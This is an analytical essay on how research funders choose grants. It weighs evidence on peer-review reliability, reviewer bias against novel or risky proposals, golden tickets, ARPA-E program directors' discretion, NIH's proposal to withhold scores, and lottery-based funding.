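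NIH staff also hand-picked the stimulus projects, so the gap might have been wider with a random selection from below the line.

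## Do reviewers mark down new and risky ideas?

A panel whose scores predict success on average can still consistently misjudge one kind of proposal. Scientists have long complained that reviewers prefer safe work. According to Wang, Guthrie and colleagues found in their review that peer review's clearest effect was a bias against innovative research.

A proposal is novel if it differs from earlier work and risky if it may well fail, though people often treat the two as the same thing. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, illustrate the difference with Marshall and Warren's 1984 hypothesis that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The hypothesis contradicted decades of medical opinion, but testing it was fairly simple. Marshall and Warren found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis.

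### A grant competition with randomly assigned reviewers

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested how reviewers respond to novelty in a real competition at a US medical school. The competition attracted 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. The organisers recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some of whom had never published on these diseases, and gave each 15 proposals at random. The evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or what the other evaluators thought.

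A librarian tagged the proposals with standard medical keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each evaluator was to a proposal's topic by comparing the proposal's keywords with those on the evaluator's own papers. They defined a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 of them were new, its novelty would be 50%.

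Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. Scores for the closest and most distant pairings differed by about one point, while the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. The organisers assigned proposals at random, so closeness must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more flaws in work close to their own. Rivalry seems less likely, because scores fell steadily with closeness and didn't drop sharply for the nearest competitors.

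At NIH, where reviewers know the applicants' names and discuss their work, closeness to the reviewers' own research may instead help a proposal. Boudreau and colleagues cite a study by Danielle Li, which found that proposals citing a panel's members were more likely to win funding.

Evaluators also seemed to prefer moderately novel proposals. At low levels of novelty, more novel proposals scored higher, and only the most novel fifth did badly. A straight line fitted to the scores puts the most novel proposals 2.7 points below the least novel, but it doesn't show the rise at low levels of novelty.

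This result is less secure than the one about closeness, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. Boudreau and colleagues adjusted for topic, length and the author's publication record, but they had the necessary data for only 689 evaluations. At about 14 evaluations per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, so the most novel fifth may have been only about ten. Those ten could have shared a weakness unrelated to their novelty.

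The most novel proposals may also have deserved lower scores. Suppose a conventional project reliably gets 100 citations, while a novel one has a 10% chance of getting 900 and otherwise gets none. The novel project's average is 90, so a reviewer who scores expected impact should mark it slightly lower. A funder looking for breakthroughs might still prefer it. Boudreau and colleagues didn't observe how the research turned out, so they couldn't tell whether evaluators had underestimated the novel proposals.

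### How criticism spreads between reviewers

Most members of an NIH panel see the assigned reviewers' scores before giving their own. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested how seeing other people's scores affects reviewers, using two more medical research competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After most evaluators scored a proposal, the researchers showed them a range of made-up scores, presented as coming from other reviewers. The evaluators could then change their own scores.

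Compared with evaluators who saw scores in line with their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by an average of 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

Part of this gap comes from the design. Evaluators who had given a very high or very low score could hardly be shown one more extreme than their own. Among evaluators who started in the middle of the scale and could have been shown either higher or lower scores, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap was larger, 0.91 against 0.51, when Lane and colleagues compared the same people's reactions to different proposals, but that estimate rests on only 305 evaluations. Criticism probably carries more weight than praise, but by a smaller margin than in the first pair of numbers.

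In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers really thought. Evaluators lowered their score in 40 of these cases, raised it in 14 and left it unchanged in the rest. The changes would have replaced four of the ten winners in one competition and two of the five in the other.

This could help explain why panel discussions push more applications below a funding line than above it. It would hurt risky proposals in particular only if their weaknesses are easier to see than their strengths, and Lane and colleagues did not measure risk. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, offer some support for this idea. They asked reviewers to score proposals based on mock critiques, and the risks in a critique predicted the score more strongly than the strengths did.

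### NIH grantees who change direction

When an R01 is about to end, its holder can ask NIH to renew it. Azoulay and Greenblatt examined 103,164 R01 funding periods from 1980 to 2015, of which NIH renewed 45%. They looked for signs of risk-taking in the papers from each period and compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth. They adjusted for the investigator's age and record, the institution, the panel and the year.

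| Sign of risk-taking | How they measured it | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth compared with safest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uneven results | Gap in citation rank between the most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | How far later papers cite the work but not its sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Change of direction | Share of keyword pairs new to the investigator in the past five years | 6.9 points lower |
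| Standing apart | Share of keyword pairs absent from other grants in the same field | 4.0 points lower |

Scientists who changed direction had a lower renewal rate, even if a panel had approved the original application in which they proposed the change.

Azoulay and Greenblatt present these as correlations, not as proof that risk-taking causes rejection. They couldn't see who had applied for renewal, so a scientist who never applied counts as not renewed. Someone who has moved to a new topic may prefer to apply for a new grant, though the lower odds make that less attractive. In 2015, NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications and 16.1% of applications for new R01s.

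Surprisingly, novel grants were more likely to be renewed, and this advantage was about as large as the penalty for risk. A grant counted as novel here if its papers used many keyword pairs that had first appeared anywhere within the previous three years. Some of these pairs probably reflected fashionable topics. The most novel proposals in Boudreau's competition combined topics that nobody had combined before, and evaluators had only the idea to judge. A renewal panel can look at published results, so novelty may be much less of a handicap once a scientist has shown that the idea works.

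A penalty for risk isn't necessarily a mistake, since some risky projects are bad bets. Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think the penalty is too large. First, it was larger for new investigators, and the penalties for changing direction and standing apart were larger in more novel areas of research. In these cases a funder knows least about what a project might be worth, and so has most to learn from funding it. Second, when NIH did renew risky grants, patents later cited their papers more often than papers from safer grants, which would make sense if panels had held risky work to a higher standard.

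The patent evidence is weaker than it looks, because a fair funder could produce the same pattern. Suppose a funder can predict every project's value perfectly and renews those worth at least 1. Suppose also that project values follow bell curves, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for safe projects, and a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 2 for risky ones. The funder will renew 16% of the safe projects and 11% of the risky ones. The renewed risky projects will still be worth more on average, about 2.0 compared with 1.5, because the values of risky projects are more spread out.

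All these scientists had already won a grant, so the data can't show how panels treat risky ideas from people who never got one. Azoulay (2023) suggested that NIH use its records, which include rejected applications, to check whether the penalty also exists at that stage.

### Scores can be useful and biased

Reviewers could be biased against bold ideas even though Li and Agha found that better-scored grants produced more highly cited papers. Suppose a panel rates 50 conventional proposals "excellent" and another 50 "good", and 10% of the excellent ones and 4% of the good ones lead to a famous paper. The panel also rates ten very novel proposals "good", although they too have a 10% chance. On average, 5% of all the proposals rated "good" would then lead to a famous paper, compared with 10% of those rated "excellent", so better scores would still go with more success even though the panel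 had underrated the novel proposals.

The 60 "good" proposals will produce three famous papers on average, a rate of 5%. Excellent proposals succeed twice as often, so the scores do predict success, even though the panel undervalued all ten novel proposals. If the funder pays only for excellent proposals, those ten won't appear in the data.

To detect this kind of bias, researchers would have to compare the success rates of novel and conventional proposals with the same score. In the example, 10% of the novel proposals rated "good" succeed, compared with 4% of the conventional ones. Li and Agha tested whether scores predicted citations and patents across all grants, so their results don't show whether reviewers have this bias.

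### Scientists who could afford to fail

Peer review may discourage scientists from submitting risky proposals in the first place. In a survey cited by Azoulay and Greenblatt, 78% of scientists supported by Fast Grants, a rapid funding programme, said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them.

In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) studied scientists who had more freedom because they were funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder that supports people rather than specific projects. HHMI investigators describe their plans only broadly, and their first review is lenient. HHMI renews more than 80% of them and gives the others two years of funding to wind down.

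Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they estimated that HHMI's support led to 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The HHMI investigators also used newer keywords and were more likely to change topics.

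The comparison is difficult because HHMI selects exceptional people. According to the blog Nintil, HHMI investigators already had 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before they were appointed, and 2.7 times as many by the end of their careers. Much of the gap therefore existed before the appointments, although it grew faster afterwards than these figures suggest if the later totals include the earlier papers.

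Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the prize-winners whose records most resembled those of HHMI investigators. But they could adjust only for what the records showed, and HHMI's selectors also interviewed candidates and looked for independence from their mentors. If those selectors were good at spotting talent, part of the 96% reflects their judgement rather than anything HHMI did for its investigators.

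As further evidence that HHMI's terms made a difference, Azoulay and colleagues pointed out that the investigators also had 35% more "flops", papers cited less than the least successful ones from before their appointment. Better scientists should have more hits and fewer flops, while scientists who take more risks should have more of both. But the HHMI investigators also published 39% more papers, so about the same proportion of their papers flopped. Their hit rate per paper rose by about 40% (1.96/1.39), which either bolder research or better selection could explain.

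Even a perfect comparison wouldn't show which of HHMI's terms mattered, because its investigators get money, prestige and protected research time as well as HHMI's tolerance for failure. A funder could separate these effects by choosing a group of scientists and randomly giving some of them longer terms and a gentler first review. The HHMI study also provides little evidence about bias in review panels, since HHMI relies on expert judgement too. It suggests, with considerable uncertainty, that good scientists do more original work when an early failure is less likely to end their funding.

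### Golden tickets

Some funders want to change how panels combine their scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, argue that averaging scores works against novel ideas because they are less likely to get high marks from every reviewer. A "golden ticket" lets one reviewer get a proposal funded even if the rest of the panel would reject it. Villum Fonden, a private Danish foundation, has given each reviewer one golden ticket per round in its Villum Experiment programme since 2017. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has proposed trials of golden tickets in its 2027 budget request.

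Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use their tickets. In Swiss data that Wang examined, at least one reviewer voted above the funding boundary for 53 of 239 rejected proposals (22%).

A golden ticket can help a novel proposal only if at least one reviewer likes it. In Boudreau's competition, evaluators disagreed no more about novel proposals than about others, even though they gave the most novel ones lower scores. Wang also cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally at every level of novelty. But reviewers in Gallo and Schmaling's experiment disagreed more about riskier proposals. Golden tickets may therefore help risky proposals more than very novel ones.

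In September 2026, Wang tested golden tickets as well as average scores on the 10,625 rejected ICLR papers. To find papers with a lone supporter, Wang measured the gap between each paper's two highest scores, then adjusted for its average score and number of reviewers. For example, scores of 8, 4 and 4 have the same average as 6, 5 and 5, but a gap of four points instead of one.

With 10% more places each year, choosing by average score would have given a mean citation percentile 7.75 points higher than choosing those with a lone supporter (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). The lone-supporter rule did about as well as a lottery, with an estimated result 1.1 points worse (interval from 3.6 points worse to 1.0 better). Wang treated differences of less than five points as unimportant, but set that margin after seeing preliminary results. With 5% more places, the data were too imprecise to show that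 the rule and the lottery were equivalent.

The lone-supporter rule is a rather harsh proxy for a golden ticket because it deliberately ignores the average score. A reviewer with a ticket would probably use it on a favourite that other reviewers may also have liked somewhat. When Wang ranked papers by their single highest score, the top papers beat the lottery by 5.6 points, only a point less than those chosen by average score. That advantage disappeared after adjusting for the average.

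Wang also matched papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers. In 698 such pairs, the paper with at least one score high enough for acceptance did only 0.2 points better (−2.6 to 2.8). One enthusiastic review seems to be a good sign mainly because it raises the average. This evidence suggests that a funder with money for a few more projects would do better to move further down its existing ranking than to choose proposals with one enthusiastic review.

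The evidence on reviewer disagreement in general is less clear. In an earlier study cited by Wang, Xie and colleagues found that ICLR papers that divided reviewers received more citations, even among rejected papers. In Wang's data, choosing the papers with the most varied scores beat a lottery by 1.9 points, but chance could explain the difference.

ICLR's reviewers could read the results of the work they were judging, which matters especially for golden tickets. A lone supporter of a proposal may know something the other reviewers don't, such as that a difficult technique has just become reliable. Once there is a paper, everyone can see the result, and many failed projects never become papers. So Wang's test can show whether a lone supporter judges completed work well, but not whether a lone supporter can tell which risky project will succeed.

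Citation percentiles also understate the rare successes that golden tickets are meant to find. A paper at the 100th percentile counts for one point more than a paper at the 99th, even if it has 50 times as many citations. Each of Wang's rules chose 686 papers, so replacing one median paper with the most-cited paper of its year would raise the average by less than 0.1 points. A lone-supporter rule could therefore select several more breakthroughs than a lottery without a noticeably higher average.

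ICLR's reviewers also did not have to choose a single paper to rescue. Having to choose might have made them think harder about which one deserved it. Villum Fonden's reviewers have made that kind of choice since 2017, but the published study of the programme relies on surveys and interviews about how grantees see risk. Wang suggests using the foundation's records to compare the projects that reviewers rescued with other ways of spending the same money. To test the case for golden tickets, that comparison would need to count exceptional results as well as average ones.

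## Do program managers choose better than panels?

A golden ticket lets a reviewer overrule a panel once, but at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative technology for the US military, one manager can choose all the projects in a programme. Nobody has shown that these managers choose better than panels would. The best evidence comes from a study of a similar agency for energy research, where staff often departed from the reviewers' ranking. The projects they picked against the reviewers' advice did about as well as the others in their first few years, but the study was too small to rule out large differences in either direction.

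### How the ARPA model works

DARPA hires scientists and engineers for short terms and lets them decide which proposals to fund. They may ask outside experts for advice but don't have to follow it. Congress created the Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) on the same model, and it began funding projects in 2009. Britain set up its own version, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), in 2023.

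According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law gives ARPA-E program directors discretion over which projects to recommend, so they don't have to follow reviewers' scores. Directors serve renewable three-year terms. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, add that people who can't spend a career at the agency have little reason to build a record of safe choices.

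A director first designs a programme around a technical target. The target for a 2010 battery programme was an electric-car battery system costing at most $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. About three outside experts score each full proposal from 1 to 5 (best), and applicants can reply to the experts' comments. The director then recommends projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always agrees.

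A director who chooses the whole set can consider how the projects fit together, which is hard for reviewers who each see only a few proposals. Suppose five proposals each have a 20% chance of meeting the target. If they use unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If all five depend on the same untested material, that chance may be barely above 20%. So a director could sensibly pass over the second-best proposal because it resembles the best one. The battery programme backed new anode materials, new manufacturing processes and designs that didn't use lithium.

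Directors also keep control after the award. The agency agrees milestones with each team, and staff can then abandon a project, shrink it or expand it (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020, *Know when to fold ‘em*). Among 165 completed projects in Goldstein and Kearney's later study, the average length grew from 2.2 to 2.7 years and the average award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million, so on balance staff expanded projects.

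Being able to stop projects early reduces the money lost to bad forecasts. Suppose a funder has $20 million, a full project costs $2 million, and each idea has a 10% chance of working. Funding ten projects in full produces one success on average. Now suppose the funder first spends $250,000 on each idea, then uses the early results to stop two thirds of the projects that would fail and none that would succeed. It pays the remaining $1.75 million for only 40% of the ideas, so the average cost per idea falls to $950,000. It can try 21 ideas and expect about two successes. This gain depends on how informative the early results are. If the funder stopped the same share of projects at random, it would expect fewer than one success.

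Funders can also combine staged funding with peer review. In the Good Science Project's *Jeffrey Marqusee (formerly a DOD research funder)*, Marqusee describes setting aside money at the US Department of Defense for high-risk proposals, because too many of the usual proposals were incremental. He and one program manager chose the projects without outside review, though neither was necessarily an expert in the field. They gave each project limited funding for 12 to 18 months. If the idea showed promise, the scientist could apply for a large grant through normal peer review, where reviewers would have some early results to judge.

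### Which proposals ARPA-E's directors picked

ARPA-E collected reviewers' scores, but its directors could ignore them, so Goldstein and Kearney could compare the directors' choices with a strict ranking by average score. They examined 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. They called a funded project "promoted" if it would not have been funded had ARPA-E chosen the same number of proposals by average score alone. Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55% were promoted.

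The comparable figure for new R01 grants at NIH in 2007 and 2008 was about 15%, so ARPA-E's directors clearly used their freedom. But the 55% partly reflects the ordinary unreliability of reviewers' scores, because a second panel would also have picked many different winners. ARPA-E selected 31% of the proposals, so directors choosing at random would have promoted about 69%. At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, one committee rejected 51% of the papers that the other accepted, and random choice would have led it to reject 77%. The directors therefore departed from the ranking about 80% as often as they would have by choosing at random, while the NeurIPS committees disagreed about 66% as often. By this rough comparison, a director disagrees with the reviewers somewhat more than another set of reviewers would.

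The directors still tended to choose proposals with higher average scores. One extra point in the average was associated with a 19-percentage-point higher chance of selection, compared with 47 percentage points if ARPA-E had selected proposals by average score alone.

Among proposals with the same average score, directors favoured those on which reviewers disagreed. In Goldstein and Kearney's model, a proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 2 was about 14 percentage points more likely to win than one with three 3s. Directors seemed to be looking for at least one strongly supportive reviewer, since a high top score improved a proposal's chances while a low bottom score made little difference. The evidence for a general preference for disagreement is a bit fragile, because it was no longer statistically significant when Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews. The preference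 for a high top score became stronger.

Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers described as "creative". If one of three reviewers used the word, the proposal was about 13 percentage points more likely to win than another with the same average score. But only about 2% of reviews, roughly 70, used it. Goldstein and Kearney also tested 15 words, and with that many tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in ten.

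In interviews, several directors said they ignored the scores and read the comments. Staff also said a director might discount a reviewer who worked on a distant topic or tended to mark harshly. This could be an advantage over averaging the scores, since in the Danish data scores strongly predicted success only when the reviewer had close expertise. Goldstein and Kearney couldn't test this possibility because most reviewers had scored only a few proposals.

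### How the promoted projects turned out

The table compares promoted projects with the other projects that directors funded, after adjusting for programme, type of organisation and size of the initial award. The intervals were calculated from the standard errors that Goldstein and Kearney report.

| Outcome | Share of all projects | Promoted compared with others, in percentage points | 95% interval |
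| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Progress towards a market, such as private funding or a new company | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 | −16 to +13 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are very wide. The data are compatible with promoted projects being 20 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, or 25 points more likely. As with the heart institute's stimulus grants, finding no clear difference doesn't show that the groups performed equally.

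Goldstein and Kearney also tried defining promotion by a proposal's lowest score and by its highest. Projects promoted despite a low minimum score were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application. This was the only one of 15 comparisons to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and chance alone would produce about one.

A larger sample would make the estimates more precise, but it wouldn't show whether directors choose better than panels, because nobody knows what the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have achieved. Suppose 40% of promoted projects and 40% of other funded projects succeed. Perhaps scores predict nothing, and a lottery among the low-scoring proposals would also have had a 40% success rate. Or perhaps the typical low-scoring proposal had only a 25% chance, and the directors found the better ones. The results for funded projects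 would be the same in both cases. Wang makes the related criticism that the study doesn't compare directors' choices with other ways of spending the same money.

The outcomes are also a limited test because ARPA-E exists to transform the US energy system, which would take decades, and even the oldest projects began only six years before the study ended. A project that produces one minor patent counts the same in the table as one that eventually makes electric cars much cheaper. If directors took bolder risks than a panel would, the benefit should come mostly from a few enormous successes, and a sample of 165 young projects could easily contain none. Goldstein and Kearney also found no clear difference in highly cited papers, issued patents or the amount of private investment, but they measured these only a few years after the projects began.

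Directors also managed the projects they had chosen. If they gave extra help to the ones they had backed against advice, the results would partly reflect that help. So an agency that let its staff choose projects but not guide or stop them might get worse results than ARPA-E did.

### When staff depart from a panel's ranking

Staff at funders with panels also use discretion, though usually less often. In Lindner and Nakamura's data on new R01s, the share of awards made out of score order ranged from 3% at NIH's institute on aging to 42% at its small centre for complementary medicine.

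The most favourable evidence about these staff choices comes from Li and Agha. Among the about 1,400 grants in their data that scored worse than the 50th percentile, those with worse scores received more citations. Li and Agha take this as a sign that program officers who make a rare exception can find applications that are better than their scores indicate.

This is some evidence that staff know things the scores don't capture, but it comes from the cases where staff should look best, because someone who funds one poorly scored application in 100 can wait for a very strong case. Suppose staff judgement correlates with later results at 0.2 and results follow a bell curve. The top 1% of applications by that judgement would then average 0.53 standard deviations above the whole group, but the top 20% would average only 0.28. Staff with the same skill would therefore add about half as much per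 grant if they chose a fifth of the applications themselves. The staff who made these exceptions could also read the panel's critiques, so their choices drew on the panel's work.

Program managers' success with rare exceptions may not extend to thousands of awards. The projects that NIH staff picked with the 2009 stimulus money received fewer citations than regular ones, though the staff had to spend that money quickly, which may have limited their choices.

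*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020) is less favourable to staff. Among applicants for NIH's postdoctoral fellowships, panel scores predicted later research independence better than staff discretion did. This comparison also has selection problems. Staff rarely need to intervene for applicants with outstanding scores, so the applicants they choose already differ from the clear winners. Staff may also pass over a strong applicant to support a neglected field, which will make them seem bad at predicting success even if they judged every applicant correctly.

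At NSF, a scheme called Small Grants for Exploratory Research let program officers make small awards without outside review. In an evaluation listed in New Things Under the Sun's *Can taste beat peer review?*, Wagner and Alexander (2013) judged that the scheme had supported some transformative work. But this may partly reflect which ideas scientists chose to bring to program officers, and some of the projects might have succeeded under any method of selection. To credit the program officers' judgement, a study would need to compare their choices with similar small grants that a panel had picked.

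### NIH gives its staff more discretion

NIH is now relying more on staff judgement despite this thin evidence. NIH (2025) announced in November that its institutes would stop relying on funding lines, which about half of them had used. Since the January 2026 council round, institutes have had to consider the scores together with the written critiques, their own priorities, applicants' career stages, the geographic spread of funding and the money available. NIH argued that funding lines had confused some applicants and that reviewers provide valuable information beyond the overall score. It also said the change was smaller than some people believed, because some institutes already worked this way.

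The August 2026 proposal to withhold scores would go further. NIH would label the top 25% of applications "most competitive" and the next 25% "competitive", and hide the final scores from applicants, program staff, institute leaders and advisory councils. They would all still receive the critiques and the assigned reviewers' scores on individual criteria. NIH expects this to help program officers use their own expertise and to focus attention on what reviewers wrote. It also says the change would align its practice with that of NSF and the Departments of Energy and Agriculture.

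A rough calculation shows how much information staff would lose. Suppose NIH funds half of the "most competitive" applications. The funded applications would average about the 6th percentile if NIH chose them by score, and between the 12th and 13th if it chose at random within the category. At 9.6 citations per percentile point, the difference is about 60 citations per grant, compared with an average of 291. Staff could make up for this if their own judgement had a correlation of only about 0.12 with later citations. That is a weak correlation, but there is little evidence on whether program officers would achieve it when making thousands of choices.

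Staff who can see the scores can combine them with their own judgement. If the scores and the judgement were unrelated and each correlated with citations at 0.12, the best combination would correlate at about 0.17. Withholding the scores would therefore improve the forecasts only if staff currently give them too much weight. NIH believes that funding lines encouraged this, which is plausible because about 85% of new R01 awards once followed the ranking. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS, 2026) disagrees, arguing in its comments on the proposal that "imperfect information is far more useful than none".

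AIBS also points out that only the final score includes the votes of the whole panel after its discussion. The critiques and the separate marks come from the assigned reviewers alone. This is correct, but the loss may be smaller than this suggests, because the other members' votes are closely related to the assigned reviewers' scores.

Applicants would also lose guidance. Marcum (2026) notes in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review* that a scientist labelled "competitive" couldn't tell whether the application had narrowly missed funding or needed a complete redesign. Marcum also expects that program officers who can't see the ranking may build their own from the critiques, without documenting it. If they do, the proposal would replace a weak but recorded ranking with one that nobody could check.

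The Society for Neuroscience complains that NIH has not published the evidence behind the proposal or named the working group that recommended it. NIH says the group reviewed research on how well scores predict scientific results. But that research gives little support for hiding a difference as large as that between the 1st and 25th percentiles.

### The risk of political influence

The Society for Neuroscience warns that peer review would become an eligibility screen, and that administrative priorities would have more influence over which eligible applications win. At present, anyone with access to the scores can see when an institute passes over a highly ranked application and can ask why. Without scores, a council would find it much harder to notice if an institute regularly passed over the applications reviewers thought were best.

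This concern became more pressing in August 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that requires agencies to have senior political appointees review grants and treats peer reviewers' recommendations as advisory. The Research Policy Dispatch describes the order as groundwork for broader intervention in award decisions. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, has rejected the suggestion that politics will drive the agency's choices. Bloomberg Law's *NIH Director Shares New Policy to Drive Grant Funding Decisions* (2025) quotes him as saying "These are not political" about the strategic plans that institutes use to build their portfolios.

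ARPA-E's experience offers limited reassurance about other agencies, because its directors choose projects to meet a published technical target. An outsider can ask whether a project might plausibly lead to a $250 battery. An NIH institute that must balance merit, geography, career stage and national priorities could justify a much wider range of choices. ARPA-E also kept the reviewers' scores and let outside researchers analyse them. Without that analysis, the public would not know that its directors promoted about half of their projects.

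There is little evidence yet of how NIH's staff have used their new freedom. DrugMonkey, who served on a panel whose applications were up for funding in fiscal 2026, later looked up which ones had been funded. There were fewer than DrugMonkey remembered getting excellent scores, and some of them seemed unlikely to have scored very well. This is one reviewer's memory of one panel, and DrugMonkey didn't know the final scores. DrugMonkey also asks, half seriously, whether reviewers should start praising proposals in the administration's preferred language. If they did, the critiques would become less informative just as NIH asked its staff to rely on them more.

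Several critics have suggested compromises. AIBS would let staff and councils keep seeing the scores and test any change on a small scale first. The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, or FASEB, wants NIH to report the categories alongside the scores and keep an auditable record of review outcomes. Marcum instead wants NIH to publish the scores of every application, funded or not. Outside researchers could then see how often staff depart from the ranking and, where rejected applicants find other support, what became of their work.

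Comments closed on 13 October 2026, and NIH does not appear to have announced a decision by early December. It has promised to publish an analysis of the responses. NIH has confirmed that applications discussed for the January 2027 council round will still receive an overall impact score.

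## Is a weak score worth its cost, or would a lottery do as well?

Suppose NIH can fund a tenth of its applications. It could ask its panels for a full ranking and fund the top tenth, or ask them only to identify the best fifth and fund a random half of those. Funding by rank should produce more citations on average, but whether the ranking is worth having depends on how many more and on what it costs.

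### What a weak score gains

When a funder picks the best-scored proposals instead of drawing at random from the same pool, the average gain per grant is

gain = r × i × σ

Here r is the correlation between scores and outcomes, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen proposals' average score is above the pool's average, measured in standard deviations of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, i is 0.80 when the funder takes the top-scoring half of the pool and 1.40 when it takes the top fifth.

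For the grants that Fang and colleagues analysed, r is about 0.088 and σ is about 605 citations. Funding the better half therefore gains 0.088 × 0.80 × 605 ≈ 43 citations per grant over a random draw. The slope of their fitted line, 9.6 citations per percentile point, gives a similar gain of 48, because the better half of the applications between percentiles 0 and 20 averages five points better than the whole group.

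The same scores account for less than 1% of the variation in citations. That percentage is the square of the correlation between scores and citations (r²), but the gain from choosing grants by score is proportional to the correlation itself (r). On the same assumptions, a perfect score would gain about 480 citations per grant, so the real one achieves roughly 9% of the possible gain.

The average NIH grant in these data had 291 citations. If a lottery produced that average, 87 grants chosen by score would earn about as many citations as 100 chosen by lottery. NIH could then spend up to 13% of its grant money on ranking good applications before a lottery would produce more citations for the same money. But NIH could get about a quarter of the gain from applicants' publication records alone, and excluding that share lowers the limit to about 10%.

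### What review costs

NIH's direct costs are far below that limit. *Research Funding: the Case for a Modified Lottery* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) puts the annual budget of the office that runs most NIH reviews at $110 million, which covered about 75,000 applications and 2,500 panel meetings. That is around $1,500 per application and 0.4% of the roughly $27 billion NIH was spending on outside research.

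However, applicants bear most of the cost. An Australian estimate cited by Bornmann and Schweiger puts their share at 85%, with decisions accounting for 10% and administration for 5%. If NIH's $110 million were the other 15%, the total would be about $730 million, still under 3% of the grant money. This rough figure leaves out some of the reviewers' time, but the total would have to be several times larger to reach 10%.

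Smaller grants and lower success rates make the comparison much less favourable to review. A study cited in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023) estimated that researchers in Australia spent 550 working years preparing 3,723 proposals for one round of medical research funding in 2012. Only 21% succeeded, so applicants spent about eight months of work for each grant awarded. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* gives a more extreme example, a $25,000 fellowship that attracted 100 applications one year and 160 another. With 100 applicants, the time spent applying is worth more than the fellowship if each applicant spends more than $250 worth of time.

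A lottery saves applicants time only if the funder asks them for less writing or holds the draw before they write full proposals. A German foundation that supports innovation in university teaching did both in its 2024 round, which Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) describe in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*. In that round, 6,033 people submitted a summary of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation drew 500 of them at random, received 461 full proposals and funded 152 after peer review. A full proposal took the applicant and any collaborators about 72 hours, compared with 11 for the summary.

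Luebber and colleagues estimate that the round cost €4.2 million in working time, or 8% of the €50 million available, and that ordinary peer review would have cost €13.1 million, or 26%. The second figure comes from a simulation based on how likely applicants said they were to write a full proposal without the draw, which people may overstate.

An early draw also leaves reviewers with fewer proposals to choose from. Suppose 4,000 people would otherwise have written full proposals. Choosing 152 of them would have a selection intensity of about 2.2, compared with 1.1 for choosing 152 of 461. By the formula, the foundation kept about half of the gain that reviewers could have provided and saved about two thirds of the cost.

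### The modified lottery

Fang and Casadevall propose that reviewers first decide which applications are good enough to fund, and that a computer then choose among those at random. If there were money for 10% of applications, the pool might be the top 20 to 30%. Only rejected applications would get critiques, and reviewers would no longer need to meet to argue over rankings. Applications not drawn could enter the next draw four months later, but each scientist could enter only one application per draw.

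They accept that reviewers can weed out infeasible or badly conceived projects. But they argue that reviewers can't rank the rest, so the current system is "already in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random". Those benefits include an equal chance for everyone in the pool, whatever the reviewers think of the applicant's sex, race or university.

The first half of that argument overstates the evidence, because even a correlation of 0.088 adds 43 citations per grant compared with a lottery. (Ranking rejected conference papers by average score also beat a lottery in Wang's data.) But a lottery might fund unusual ideas that a ranking would reject, a possible benefit that average citations leave out. To make up the 43 citations, one lottery grant in 20 would have to go to such a project and receive about 860 more citations than the grant it displaced, which is roughly three times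 the average grant's total. This is possible because citations are spread so unevenly. But the same reviewers would first decide whether the unusual proposals enter the lottery pool.

### Drawing only near the funding line

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) uses a draw in a more limited way, for proposals so close to the funding line that reviewers' scores can't separate them. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, provide a method for identifying those proposals. Their statistical model treats each score as a combination of the proposal's quality, the assessor's tendency to mark high or low, and noise. From this it estimates the probability that any one proposal is better than any other. A proposal's expected rank is

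expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that the rival is at least as good

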